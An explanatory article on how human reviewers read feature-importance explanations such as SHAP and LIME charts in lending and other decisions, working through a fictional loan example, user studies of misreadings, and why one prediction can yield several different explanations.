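# How Reviewers Read Feature-Importance Explanations, and Whether They Reach Consistent Decisions

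## Model scores, feature-importance explanations and human review

A feature-importance explanation is a list or chart that shows how far each input to a statistical model pushed a particular prediction up or down. These inputs, called features, might include income or the number of missed payments. Some institutions have a model score each case, then show the score and the explanation to a human reviewer, who makes the decision. The explanation is meant to help reviewers use knowledge of their field that the model lacks. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu. A doctor who sees that sneezing and headache counted for the prediction, and the absence of fatigue against it, can judge whether to believe it.

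Feature-importance methods are common in finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly surveyed 118 firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Of the firms that used AI, 81% also used some method of explaining it. Feature importance (72%) and SHAP (64%), a family of methods described below, were the most popular. Firms reported fully autonomous decisions in only 2% of use cases. The survey counted the firms using these methods but did not cover whether reviewers see the explanations. Many explanations are seen only by the developers who check the model.

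### From the application to the recorded reason

A fictional applicant asks to borrow £8,000 from a bank. The bank gathers data from the application form and a credit bureau and turns them into features. Real credit models use many features, but this example uses two to keep the arithmetic short. The applicant's credit utilisation, the share of their available credit already in use, is high. Their length of credit history, the time since they first borrowed, is short.

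The bank's model, trained on the repayment records of earlier borrowers, predicts a default risk of 38%. The bank's rule is to propose refusal above 35%. The recommendation consists of this score and the proposed refusal.

A second program then computes the explanation by running the model repeatedly on altered copies of the application and working out how far each feature moved the score. This doesn't change the score, so without the second program the reviewer would still see 38% and "refuse". A reviewer who refuses may therefore be following the number and ignoring the chart, and a study that shows people a recommendation with no chart provides no evidence about how charts affect decisions.

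Someone then has to decide how to display the explanation. A bar chart is usual, but the program can also write a sentence. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, used a simple method to write such sentences. It sorts the features into those that support the prediction and those that detract from it, and describes each value as above or below average. It then states the prediction with the supporting features in order of rank, and adds the detracting ones as a caveat. For the loan, this would give something like "high risk of default, because credit utilisation is above average and credit history is shorter than average". The method keeps the ranking but has no step for stating how much each feature contributed, so a reader would not learn that one feature counted for twice as much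 as the other.

The reviewer also has information that never went into the model: bank statements, a letter from the applicant, perhaps a phone call, the bank's lending policy, and years of experience with other people's loans. The reviewer then approves the loan, refuses it or asks for more information. A decision that departs from the model's recommendation is called an override. After deciding, the reviewer writes a reason for the file and sometimes for the applicant, which may leave out the factor that most influenced the decision. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act provides for "adverse action notices" to applicants whom a lender turns down. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) cites these notices as one source of the demand for explanations.

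Two reviewers at this bank who receive the same file see the same applicant data, score and recommendation. They also see the same explanation, displayed in the same way, if the bank has fixed the explanation method and its settings. Otherwise, one case can produce several different explanations. The reviewers differ in experience and in how much risk they accept, and one may phone the applicant while the other does not. Each reviewer makes their own decision and records their own reason for it.

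### How a score divides into contributions

The explanations covered here are additive. They start from a baseline prediction, often the average over a set of cases, and give each feature a contribution, which is the signed amount by which the feature moved the prediction away from that baseline.

prediction = baseline + sum of contributions

In symbols, for a model *f* and a case *x* with *d* features:

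$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_d$$

Here φ₀ is the baseline and each other φ is one feature's contribution. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that six existing explanation methods share this additive structure and differ in how they calculate the contributions. It also introduced SHAP, which calculates them using the Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing a total among the people who produced it.

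Chen and colleagues explain the Shapley value with the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. An employee's fair pay, or Shapley value, is a weighted average of the difference that person makes to the profit, taken over every possible group of colleagues. The weights correspond to employees arriving one at a time in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average rise in profit when that person arrives, over all possible orders.

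For a model, the features take the place of the employees and the prediction takes the place of the profit:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*D* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of features that leaves out feature *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The term in brackets is the change in the prediction when feature *i* joins the group. The fraction is the share of all orders in which the features can be added where exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

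For the loan, suppose the predicted default risk is 20% when neither feature is known, 30% when only utilisation is known, 24% when only length of history is known, and 38% when both are known. The two features can be added in two orders.

| Order of arrival | Utilisation adds | Length of history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation first | 10 points (20 to 30) | 8 points (30 to 38) |
| History first | 14 points (24 to 38) | 4 points (20 to 24) |
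| Average | 12 points | 6 points |

The contributions are 12 and 6 points, and 20 + 12 + 6 = 38. Alone, the features add 10 and 4 points, but together they add 18, so each adds more when it comes second. The model penalizes the combination of heavy borrowing and a short record by an extra 4 points, which the Shapley rule splits evenly between the two features. The reviewer sees two bars, with no sign that part of each depends on the other feature.

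Most models cannot run with a missing value, so when a feature is "not known", the program fills it in with values from other applicants and averages the resulting predictions. The 30% for utilisation alone is therefore an average over made-up applicants who each have this person's utilisation and another applicant's history.

The Shapley rule is attractive because it leaves no room for discretion once *v* is settled. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive explanation meets three conditions: the parts add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes to rely on it as much or more. The exact calculation takes much more computation as features are added. Two features make four groups, but twenty make 1,048,576, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit at about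 twenty features. Beyond that, programs sample the groups or exploit the structure of the model. TreeSHAP does the latter for models built from decision trees, including the gradient-boosting models behind 32% of the use cases in the Bank of England survey. A program may also explain the model's raw score on a logarithmic scale, in which case the bars are not in percentage points.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, produces an additive explanation differently. It makes many altered copies of the case with some of its parts switched off, records the model's prediction for each, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a simple linear model to those predictions, usually with a cap on the number of features, and uses the coefficients as contributions. The person who sets up the method chooses how quickly the weights fall with distance, and the contributions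 need not add up to the prediction. In the loan example, if the full application has a weight of 1, each version missing one feature has a weight of 0.5, and the version missing both has a weight of 0.25, the best-fitting linear model starts at 18.2 and assigns 12.7 points to utilisation and 6.7 to history. These add up to 37.6, while the model's prediction is 38. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make such a regression return the Shapley values exactly.

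### What the numbers mean

The contributions explain why the model gave this prediction rather than its average one, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) put it in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. For the loan, the predicted risk is 38% and the average is 20%, with utilisation adding 12 points and history adding 6. This describes the model's arithmetic correctly, but the comparison is fairly odd, since there may be no actual applicant whose predicted risk is 20%.

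Feature-importance figures are limited even as descriptions of the model. A reviewer who distrusts the credit-history figure might subtract its 6 points and get 32%, but the model predicts 30% when credit history is unknown. The 6 points are an average over the two orders in which the features can be added, so subtracting them does not reproduce any prediction the model would make.

The contributions also do not identify causes in the world. High utilisation may be associated with default because losing a job leads to both. Chen and colleagues point out that the common version of SHAP can be interpreted as an intervention only on the model's inputs, not on the things those inputs represent. Another version fills in missing features with values that fit the known ones, and it can assign importance to a feature that the model never uses. In a mortality model that had no access to body mass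 index, this version still gave body mass index high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use.

The 12 points on the longest bar measure how far the prediction moves when the applicant's utilisation is taken into account. Predicting the risk at a lower utilisation is a separate calculation that nobody has run, so the chart does not show that paying down the cards would cut the risk by 12 points. Kumar and colleagues give an example where such advice would backfire. A model with one feature computes 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* has a population mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone with *x* = 1 scores 2 against an average score of 0, so the contribution is +2. Although this person's *x* is above average and its contribution is positive, raising *x* to 2 would lower the score to 1, because the model's maximum score is 2, reached at *x*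 = 1.

Feature contributions add up to the model's prediction whether that prediction is right or wrong, so the sum doesn't show whether it is correct. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Weerts and colleagues (2019) that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. Explanations can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. They found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which had no connection with either subject but happened to appear in the headers of the atheist messages. An absurd reason like this is good grounds for doubting a model, but a sensible-looking reason is much weaker grounds for trusting it, because a model can weigh sensible features badly.

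An out-of-scope inference is a conclusion that the explanation cannot support, such as any of those above about causes, remedies or correctness. Experiments on chart reading have found that people make such inferences. But reviewers can disagree even when none of them makes one.

### Three reviewers, one chart

Asha, Ben and Carol work for the bank and each receive the loan file separately. All three see the model's score of 38%, the proposed refusal, and the two feature-importance bars of 12 and 6 points. The file also contains a letter from a foreign bank confirming that the applicant repaid two loans there before moving to the country three years ago.

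Asha refuses. The bank set its cutoff at 35% for a reason, and she can't check how well a foreign repayment record predicts repayment here. She also thinks exceptions for applicants with good letters are unfair to those who never thought to send one.

Ben approves the application. The model counts a short credit history against the applicant, but the history is short only because the bureau's records don't cover other countries. Ben has a document that wasn't among the model's inputs, and he thinks cases like this are why reviewers are needed.

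Carol postpones the decision and asks for six months of card statements, because the larger bar is based on a single day's balance and she wants to know whether that day was typical.

None of the three reviewers has misread the chart, and a sensible manager could defend any of their decisions. But the applicant's result depends on which reviewer got the file. Between-reviewer consistency is the degree to which different reviewers make the same decision on the same case, and it is as low as possible here because all three decided differently.

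Suppose the same file comes back to Asha two months later with the name changed. She does not recognise it, and this time the letter persuades her to approve it. Her two decisions show low within-reviewer consistency, which is the degree to which one reviewer decides the same case the same way on different occasions. Reviewers can each be consistent and still disagree, as they would if Asha always refused such files and Ben always approved them. But reviewers whose own decisions vary from month to month cannot reliably agree with one another unless their decisions happen to change together.

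Reviewers can also be consistent in either sense and still be wrong, since all three could refuse someone who would have repaid. The disagreement over this file, however one measures it, does not show what effect the chart had. Asha relied on the cut-off and Ben on the letter, and each might have made the same decision from the score alone. Only Carol's request came from the chart. To find out whether the chart makes reviewers agree more or less, the bank would have to give the same file to a second group, showing them the 38% and the proposed refusal but not the two bars.

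## What people read correctly and incorrectly in a feature-importance chart

Asha, Ben and Carol all read the loan chart as the bank meant it. High utilisation counted for more than short history in this applicant's score, and both raised the predicted risk. A feature-importance chart directly supports conclusions about how the features rank for a given case and which way each one pushed the prediction.

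Reviewers usually want to know more than the chart shows, and they often use it to answer questions it doesn't settle. Ben might want to tell the applicant how to get approved next time. Carol might wonder whether a lower card balance would have brought the score down. After seeing a hundred of these charts, either might come to think of utilisation as the thing to check in every file.

### One chart, two models

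A fuller version of the loan example shows why the chart can't settle them. Suppose the applicant uses 90% of their available credit, and the program fills in missing values from just two other applicants. Both have long credit histories, and one uses 20% of their credit while the other uses 50%. The table gives the default risks that two different models predict.

| Utilisation | Long history (both models) | Short history, model A | Short history, model B |
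|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 18% | 8% |
| 50% | 25% | 30% | 40% |
| 90% | 30% | 38% | 38% |

Both models give the same four numbers as before: 20% with neither feature known (the average of 15% and 25%), 30% with only utilisation known, 24% with only history known (the average of 18% and 30% in one model, and of 8% and 40% in the other), and 38% with both known. The bars are therefore 12 and 6 points whichever model the bank built.

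Suppose the applicant pays the cards down to 50%. Under model A the risk drops to 30% and the loan is approved, but under model B the risk rises to 40%. A model that learned from only a handful of people with short histories and middling balances could easily have an odd bump like that. Ben would see the same chart in both cases, but his advice to pay the cards down to 50% would be good under model A and useless under model B.

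The chart is also a poor guide to other applicants. Suppose another applicant has a short history too but uses only 20% of their credit. Model B predicts a risk of 8% for this person, and their short history has a Shapley contribution of −1.5 points. A short history lowers this applicant's predicted risk but raises the first applicant's, because its effect depends on how much credit the person is using.

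Researchers have seen people draw the following kinds of conclusions from model explanations. Each needs evidence that the loan chart does not contain.

| Conclusion from the loan chart | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| A lower balance would reduce the predicted risk | Running the model again with a lower balance |
| Paying down to 50% would get the loan approved | Searching for changes that bring the score under the cut-off |
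| Utilisation matters most for every applicant | Contributions for many applicants |
| High utilisation makes people default | Evidence about borrowers from outside the model |
| The reasons look sensible, so the model is sound | Repayment records for people the model has scored |
| The data behind the bar are fine | Checking the data |

Any of these conclusions could still be true, but it is a mistake to think that the chart shows them. A lender may know from twenty years of experience, for example, that people who pay down their cards tend to get better scores.

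### Nine people and three explanations

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. Each looked at the file of Alex, who wanted a higher credit limit. A neural network had given Alex a score of 31 out of 100, and the lender required 50. Higher scores were better here, unlike in the loan example. The network used six features, such as the share of payments made on time, and a SHAP chart showed what each had contributed to the score.

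The interviewers asked four questions about the chart. Which three features had the biggest impact on Alex's score? Did the current value of a particular feature raise or lower the score? If that value increased, would the score go up or down? What could Alex change to reach a score of 50?

All nine participants correctly read the ranking and whether each feature raised or lowered the score. But four of them also used a feature's contribution to infer how the score would respond if the feature changed. One explained that three features "contributed negatively, so their values were low and we need to increase them". A negative contribution doesn't imply that a value is low or that increasing it would help. Credit used was among the six features, and a high value of it could lower a score just as a low rate of on-time payment could. Three participants went on to base advice for Alex on the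 signs of the bars. With only nine people, these counts show that the errors happen and how people arrive at them, but are weak evidence of how common they are.

The participants also saw two other explanations of the same score. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest set of changes that would produce the desired result. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the score would move as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. The ICE curve doesn't measure how much a feature contributed to the current score, but all nine participants used it to infer that, for example by assuming that the feature with the steepest curve was the most important. Seven treated any feature that appeared in the counterfactual as important.

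One participant noted that Alex's number of loans sat at the peak of its curve. If so, either more or fewer loans would have lowered the score, which a single signed bar cannot show.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", after a programmers' term for simplifications that work until somebody needs a detail they hide. One detail the loan chart hides is that its bars compare this applicant with an average over others. Readers can see which bar is longer without knowing this, but they need it to predict the effect of a lower balance. People who lack the detail tend to guess how the chart works.

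Showing participants more explanations didn't help much. The interviewers put all three explanations in one dashboard, and together these contained the answers to all four questions, but participants mostly picked a favourite and stuck with it. One had judged importance from the ICE curves, saw that the SHAP chart agreed, and took this as confirmation that ICE curves show importance. Another didn't understand what the increases and decreases on the SHAP chart were for, so ignored it and kept judging importance from the curves. When the interviewers asked participants to predict a second applicant's score, they assumed that the trends in Alex's curves would hold for this person too. Chromik and colleagues (2021), whose work Xuan and colleagues cite, had found people generalising in the same way from feature-importance explanations of single cases.

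Many misreadings also persisted when a chatbot fetched the right explanation for each question. While examining Alex's chart, one participant looked at feature importance for the whole model and was confused to find a different ranking. The chatbot gave participants correct information but didn't explain why the original chart could not have provided it.

### Telling people what the chart cannot show

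The researchers then built Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that compares the user's question with a written description of what the current explanation can support. If that explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot first corrects the misreading by saying why, then presents another explanation that does contain the answer. The design draws on research on teaching, which found that students give up a misconception more readily if a text both refutes it and offers an alternative.

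The study tested the Navigator on 316 people recruited online, most of whom knew little about AI or about applying for a credit limit. Half saw SHAP charts and half saw ICE curves. Within each half, one group got only the explanation and a brief note on what it conveyed, a second also had a chatbot that only explained the limits, and a third had the full Navigator. The chatbot users practised on two sample applicants and had to ask at least five questions about each. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without a chatbot. For the SHAP chart, four questions were about how the features ranked and which way each pushed the prediction. The other six were about changes, remedies and other applicants, and the right answer to all six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

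| Participants with the SHAP chart | In-scope questions answered correctly | Out-of-scope questions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Chart and brief note | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| With a chatbot that explained the limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| With a chatbot that explained the limits and added another explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% |

The 28.7% is low. The sample questions in the paper offer three or four answers each, so someone guessing at random would pick "cannot tell" about 28% of the time. The participants' in-scope answers show that they weren't guessing. They generally had an answer in mind and thought the chart supported it, even though they had been told to judge whether it gave enough information. People with ICE curves did worse, recognising 16.4% of out-of-scope questions without a chatbot and 60.6% with the full Navigator.

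The chatbot users did better on the in-scope questions, where they should have done worse if they had only learned that "cannot tell" was often the right answer and overused it. Time is a more serious concern, because the chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study and the others about 10, and no comparison group spent the extra time on something other than a chatbot. Time can't explain the 16-point gap between the two chatbots, since their users took almost equally long. The paper's overall accuracy figures are 49.3% for the chart-only group and 76.0% for the Navigator group, a little higher than the 44.3% and 71.6% implied by the table, but the order of the groups is the same either way.

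People who were told only about the SHAP chart's limits understood it better than people who saw the chart alone, but rated it as less detailed. A bank that chose its explanations by satisfaction survey might well drop the warning about limits. Adding the complementary explanation brought the ratings back up.

The questions participants typed also suggest what people want from these charts. A language model classified about 77% of them as out of scope for the explanation on the screen. For the SHAP chart, the most common kind of out-of-scope question was what the applicant should do. Participants had to ask a minimum number of questions, so some probably asked questions just to reach the minimum.

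The study tested only comprehension, a few minutes after practice. Participants did not approve or refuse any applications, so the study does not show whether people who understand the chart better make different decisions, let alone better ones. Even with the full Navigator, participants missed about a third of the out-of-scope questions.

### Easy to read and easy to over-read

An earlier experiment also looked at confidence. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people in the UK four kinds of explanation for models that predicted the risk of chronic disease. Their feature-importance chart ranked the features for the model as a whole, without plus or minus signs, so it gave less information about any one person than the loan chart does. The models were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that the explanations were accurate, so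 misreadings could not come from a chart that misdescribed its model, as they could with more complicated models.

For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it could settle and one that it couldn't. With feature importance, 68% correctly judged the statement that the chart could settle. One statement that it couldn't settle was that increasing someone's body mass index and insulin would raise their predicted risk of diabetes. The chart didn't show whether increasing any feature would raise or lower the predicted risk, so the right answer was that one couldn't tell. People who answered "true" or "false" to statements like this were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell.

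Participants understood feature importance and a map of the model's predictions better than they understood counterfactuals, but were worse at recognising what those two left out. Even with counterfactuals, only 39% recognised what was missing. Xuan and colleagues conclude that an easy explanation makes people less alert to its limits. That may be right, but each kind of explanation came with its own statements, and some may simply have been more tempting than others. For example, most people have heard that a high body mass index goes with diabetes, which makes it hard to answer "cannot infer". The evidence is firmer that people who did well on the in-scope statements were no better at spotting the out-of-scope ones. A bank that tests whether its reviewers can find the longest bar in a chart therefore won't learn whether they understand what it means.

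### People who build models

Training in machine learning helps less than one might hope. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched eleven data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model, which is simple enough to plot feature by feature without a separate explanation method. All eleven had a printed tutorial.

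The researchers had tampered with the data. For example, they had changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, so predicted income jumped at exactly that age. Four of the eleven participants expressed some suspicion. One participant saw the jump, admitted not knowing why it was there, and decided that it made sense. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems in the exercise but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The charts accurately showed the model's strange behavior at age 38, but some participants took them as evidence that the data was sound when they could have used them to find the fault.

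Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. They were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but no less confident that the explanations were reasonable and no less willing to deploy the model. Across all the groups, about two-thirds rated the model highly for readiness, though few could accurately describe what the charts displayed. The more experienced data scientists were less inclined to approve a model with nonsensical explanations.

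Collaris and colleagues (2022), also cited by Xuan and colleagues, found that data scientists' expectations of feature importance for single cases did not consistently match the methods' assumptions. This could happen when someone who has learned from SHAP that the bars add up to the prediction expects the same of LIME, where they need not.

Interpretability tools may even leave practitioners knowing less. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 119 practitioners. Those with access to the tools spent a fifth as long on the task as those without, and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. A chart gives a plausible answer almost at once, and the paper attributes these results to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough.

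Experience changes how people approach the tools. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions with 23 data scientists, in which curiosity drove the novices while the experts cared about efficiency and were more careful. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026), ten novices and ten experts worked with SHAP and two other kinds of explanation. The novices rated the explanations more highly and the experts complained more about missing detail, although with so few people the difference could be chance (p = 0.08). Four in five participants managed to produce and analyse a SHAP explanation. This tested whether they could use the software, and someone could pass while believing that every bar is a recommendation.

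These experts know about models, whereas a loan officer or a doctor may know a great deal about the cases and nothing about Shapley values. We can't assume that such reviewers fall somewhere between the lay participants and the data scientists, because knowledge of the cases can affect how someone reads a chart in ways that studying either group would not reveal.

### Why two people read one chart differently

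Carol questioned the longest bar because she knew it was based on a single day's balance. A reviewer who doesn't know this will probably read the same bar as a fact about how the applicant lives. Both can rank the bars correctly and still form different views of the applicant. Domain knowledge helps here, but it also lets reviewers fill the chart's gaps with guesses. Because those guesses are often right, it is harder to notice when a model is an exception. Under model B, an experienced lender who knows that lower balances are better would be the least likely to suspect the bump at 50%.

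Prior beliefs also affect which explanations people find convincing. One of the data scientists in the survey by Kaur and colleagues approved of the model predicting higher incomes for widowed people, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit, though the chart contained nothing about inheritance. Another saw one of the charts with rearranged names and still used it to describe a plausible person who was college-educated, married, in full-time work and therefore well paid. People can easily make a story out of a list of features, and those with different prior beliefs will make different ones.

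Many of these stories are causal. People usually ask for reasons because they want to change something or know who is to blame, so they naturally read a bar as something they can change to move the score. The participant who wanted to increase the features with negative contributions was treating a description of Alex's current score as instructions. A reviewer who does this may ask an applicant to pay down a card, while a colleague who reads the chart only as a breakdown of the score would not, and the two will then write different reasons in the file.

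The format of the chart also matters. SHAP software can draw a force plot, which lays the contributions end to end along one line. A participant in the first study by Kaur and colleagues asked whether they were supposed to have calipers to measure them, and also noticed that different charts had different scales. Many others missed the difference in scales, so they misjudged how much individual features had contributed. In the survey, people with the generalised additive model read their charts more accurately than people with SHAP and found the work less taxing. The two groups were looking at different models, so the charts may not fully explain these differences.

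An explanation written as a sentence, like the one for the loan, has no scale to misread, but readers have to guess how much each feature mattered.

### Choosing features that people understand

A reviewer who has never heard of a feature can see that its bar is the longest but can do very little with that information. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) suggest choosing model features that people understand. They ask people to rate each feature on a five-point scale covering how it is measured and how it relates to the outcome. Then they take the ten features that predict best and keep the five that people understand best. The researchers thought the resulting explanations were clearer, but they had not yet tested them with anyone else.

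In a September 2026 trial with users, Rossberg and colleagues built models to predict which customers would leave a phone company and which patients smoked. They built each model once with the five most informative features and once with five that were both informative and understandable. In the smoking model, age and weight replaced a liver enzyme and serum creatinine. Surprisingly, people gave low ratings to hearing in the right ear, perhaps because of the units.

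How much participants favored the more understandable features depended on how the researchers asked. When 59 participants rated explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50, explanations with the more understandable features scored 1.03 points higher for the phone-company data and 0.08 higher for the medical data on smokers. Neither difference was statistically significant. When another 60 participants saw both versions side by side and picked the one they understood better, they chose the more understandable features in 185 of 300 comparisons for the phone-company data and 200 of 300 for the medical data. Side-by-side comparison is the more sensitive test, and people may well prefer understandable features when they see both versions but hardly miss them when they see only one, as a reviewer at work does.

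The ratings also depended on the rater. After allowing for which version participants saw, consistent differences between them accounted for 55% of the remaining variation in the phone data and 80% in the medical data. Some people gave high marks to almost everything and others didn't, so if an institution asks only one or two reviewers whether its explanations are clear, the answers will mostly reflect how those reviewers tend to rate.

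Choosing understandable features barely reduced accuracy. In the medical data, balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for smokers and non-smokers, was about 75.5% with either set of five features. A similar model with all 24 features reached 83%. The comparison is rough because the researchers hadn't tuned the two models in the same way, but limiting the model to five features seems to have reduced accuracy more than choosing understandable ones.

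Participants in this trial reported which explanation they felt they understood. They may not have actually understood it, since people in the experiment on disease models were poor at seeing the limits of the explanations they found easiest. People are far more likely to have theories about age and weight than about serum creatinine, so a chart full of familiar features could leave reviewers better informed about what went into the score but also more inclined to invent reasons for it. Rossberg and colleagues can't rule this out because they asked no questions whose right answer was "cannot tell".

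## Why one case can produce several different explanations

Asha and Ben could open the same loan file, see the same 38% prediction, and find different features at the top of the chart, even if the model hasn't changed. The program that computes the explanation may have randomly drawn different comparison applicants, or the bank may use different explanation methods in different branches. When the same prediction has several valid but different explanations, this is called explanation multiplicity.

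Researchers first studied the problem as a disagreement between methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the sizes of the contributions weren't comparable across methods, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

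Settling on a single method would seem to solve this, but later work found that one method can also disagree with itself.

### Running SHAP twice

SHAP programs usually replace missing features with values from randomly chosen people, so two runs on the same case can produce different contributions. If the program also samples groups of features, that can add to the difference.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much this matters. They controlled the randomness with seeds, which are numbers that start a program's random draws. Reusing a seed normally repeats the same draws. One seed governed the model's training and another governed the explanation. They tested the effect of the explainer by keeping the trained model fixed and explaining each case five times with different explainer seeds. They tested the effect of training by keeping the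 explainer's settings fixed and varying the training seed. Five runs give ten pairs to compare for each case. Each run drew 100 comparison people, a number common in SHAP's own tutorials.

They then compared the explanations in several ways. Euclidean distance takes the change in each feature's contribution, squares it, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Jaccard distance considers only which features are in the top three:

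$$1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

*A* and *B* are the top-three sets from two runs. The distance between them is 0 if they match, 0.5 if one feature differs, 0.8 if two differ and 1 if all three do. Rank-biased overlap, another of their measures, compares the whole ranking but gives more weight to the highest-ranked features.

These measures can give opposite impressions. Suppose the bank's model had six features instead of two, and two runs gave these contributions in percentage points:

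| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | **4.2** | **4.0** |
| Length of history | **3.1** | 2.8 |
| Missed payments | **3.0** | 2.7 |
| Income | 2.9 | **3.1** |
| Loan amount | 2.8 | **3.2** |
| Age of newest account | 2.0 | 2.2 |

No contribution moves by more than 0.4 points and both columns add up to 18, but two of the top three features (in bold) change. The Euclidean distance between the runs is only about 0.7 points, while the Jaccard distance is 0.8. A reviewer looking at a bar chart would see four bars of nearly equal length in both runs and might not care about their order. The two runs would look like different accounts of the applicant if each were described in a sentence that named only the top three features.

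Hwang and colleagues tested five kinds of model on four datasets. The highest rates of disagreement came from the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data:

| Dataset | People | Features | Pairs of runs with different top threes |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% |

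The leading feature differed in only 4.4% of pairs in the German Credit data and 5.9% in the diabetes data. It differed in 42.9% of pairs in Give Me Some Credit, a dataset that records whether borrowers fell seriously behind on payments. In that dataset, feature rankings were sometimes less stable for confident predictions than for uncertain ones, perhaps because the features' contributions were small and close together.

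The researchers called a pair unstable if the Euclidean distance between its explanations exceeded a threshold, which they based on the distance between randomly generated explanations. The share of these pairs above the threshold rounded to zero. But the threshold was generous. Their formula gives about 12.5 percentage points for Give Me Some Credit, a dataset in which only 6.7% of borrowers fell seriously behind.

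The main example is Alice, a loan applicant from the German Credit data whom the model gave a 94% chance of being a bad credit risk. One run highlighted her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. Another run on the same model highlighted three different features: her savings, checking account and credit history. Near ties don't fully explain the difference, since the contribution of her existing credit lines ranged from 0.4 to 8.4 points over five runs. Alice's case is unusually unstable, though. For the median applicant in the same data, three features each stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

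### Choosing the baseline applicants

Random sampling gives each run a slightly different set of baseline applicants. A bank can also choose a different set deliberately, which can change the explanation much more. The first row of this table is the original loan explanation under model A, in which paying down the cards reduces the risk. The other rows use different baseline applicants.

| Baseline applicants | Baseline risk | Utilisation adds | History adds |
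|---|---|---|---|
| Long histories, using 20% and 50% | 20% | 12 points | 6 points |
| Short histories, using 20% and 50% | 24% | 14 points | 0 points |
| Long history, using 90% | 30% | 0 points | 8 points |

Each row is an exact calculation for the same applicant and model, and adds up to 38%. The applicant's short history contributes nothing when everyone in the baseline also has a short history, but accounts for the whole difference when the baseline is someone who borrows just as heavily but has a long history.

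More computing power won't help the bank choose which row to show the reviewer, because the rows answer different questions. If the bank wants to know why this applicant scored worse than its typical customer, it should use typical customers as the baseline. If it wants to know why the applicant missed the cut-off, recently approved applicants might be a better baseline.

### Eight versions of a missing feature

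The program also needs a rule for filling in missing features. It might use an average, take values from other people, or take values only from people who resemble the applicant. Each rule gives a different *v*(*S*), the prediction when only some features are known, and therefore a different Shapley value.

The explainable AI (XAI) study *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight such formulations. Its 37 participants completed 3,735 case reviews on five datasets covering maternal health, credit, income and card fraud. They saw the model's score for each case and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four largest contributions with short sentences generated from them. Participants judged whether the case was risky, then rated their confidence and whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

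The results below are odds ratios. A clarity ratio above 1 means people were more likely than average to call the explanation clear, and a confidence ratio above 1 means they reported more confidence than people who saw no explanation.

| Formulation | How it fills in missing features | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | With zeros | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean baseline | With averages | 1.17 | 1.49 |
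| Uniform | With any value in a set range, all equally likely | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | With values taken together from another case | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal | With values drawn separately for each feature | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | With values from cases that share the known features | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | With values from an altered case that gets a target outcome | 1.25 | 1.55 |
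| Filtered conditional | With values from cases whose scores fall in a chosen range | 0.68 | 1.30 |

People found the joint-marginal version clearest, even though drawing each value separately can create combinations that no real person has. The conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline versions raised confidence most. None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. The odds ratio for the joint-marginal version could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.7.

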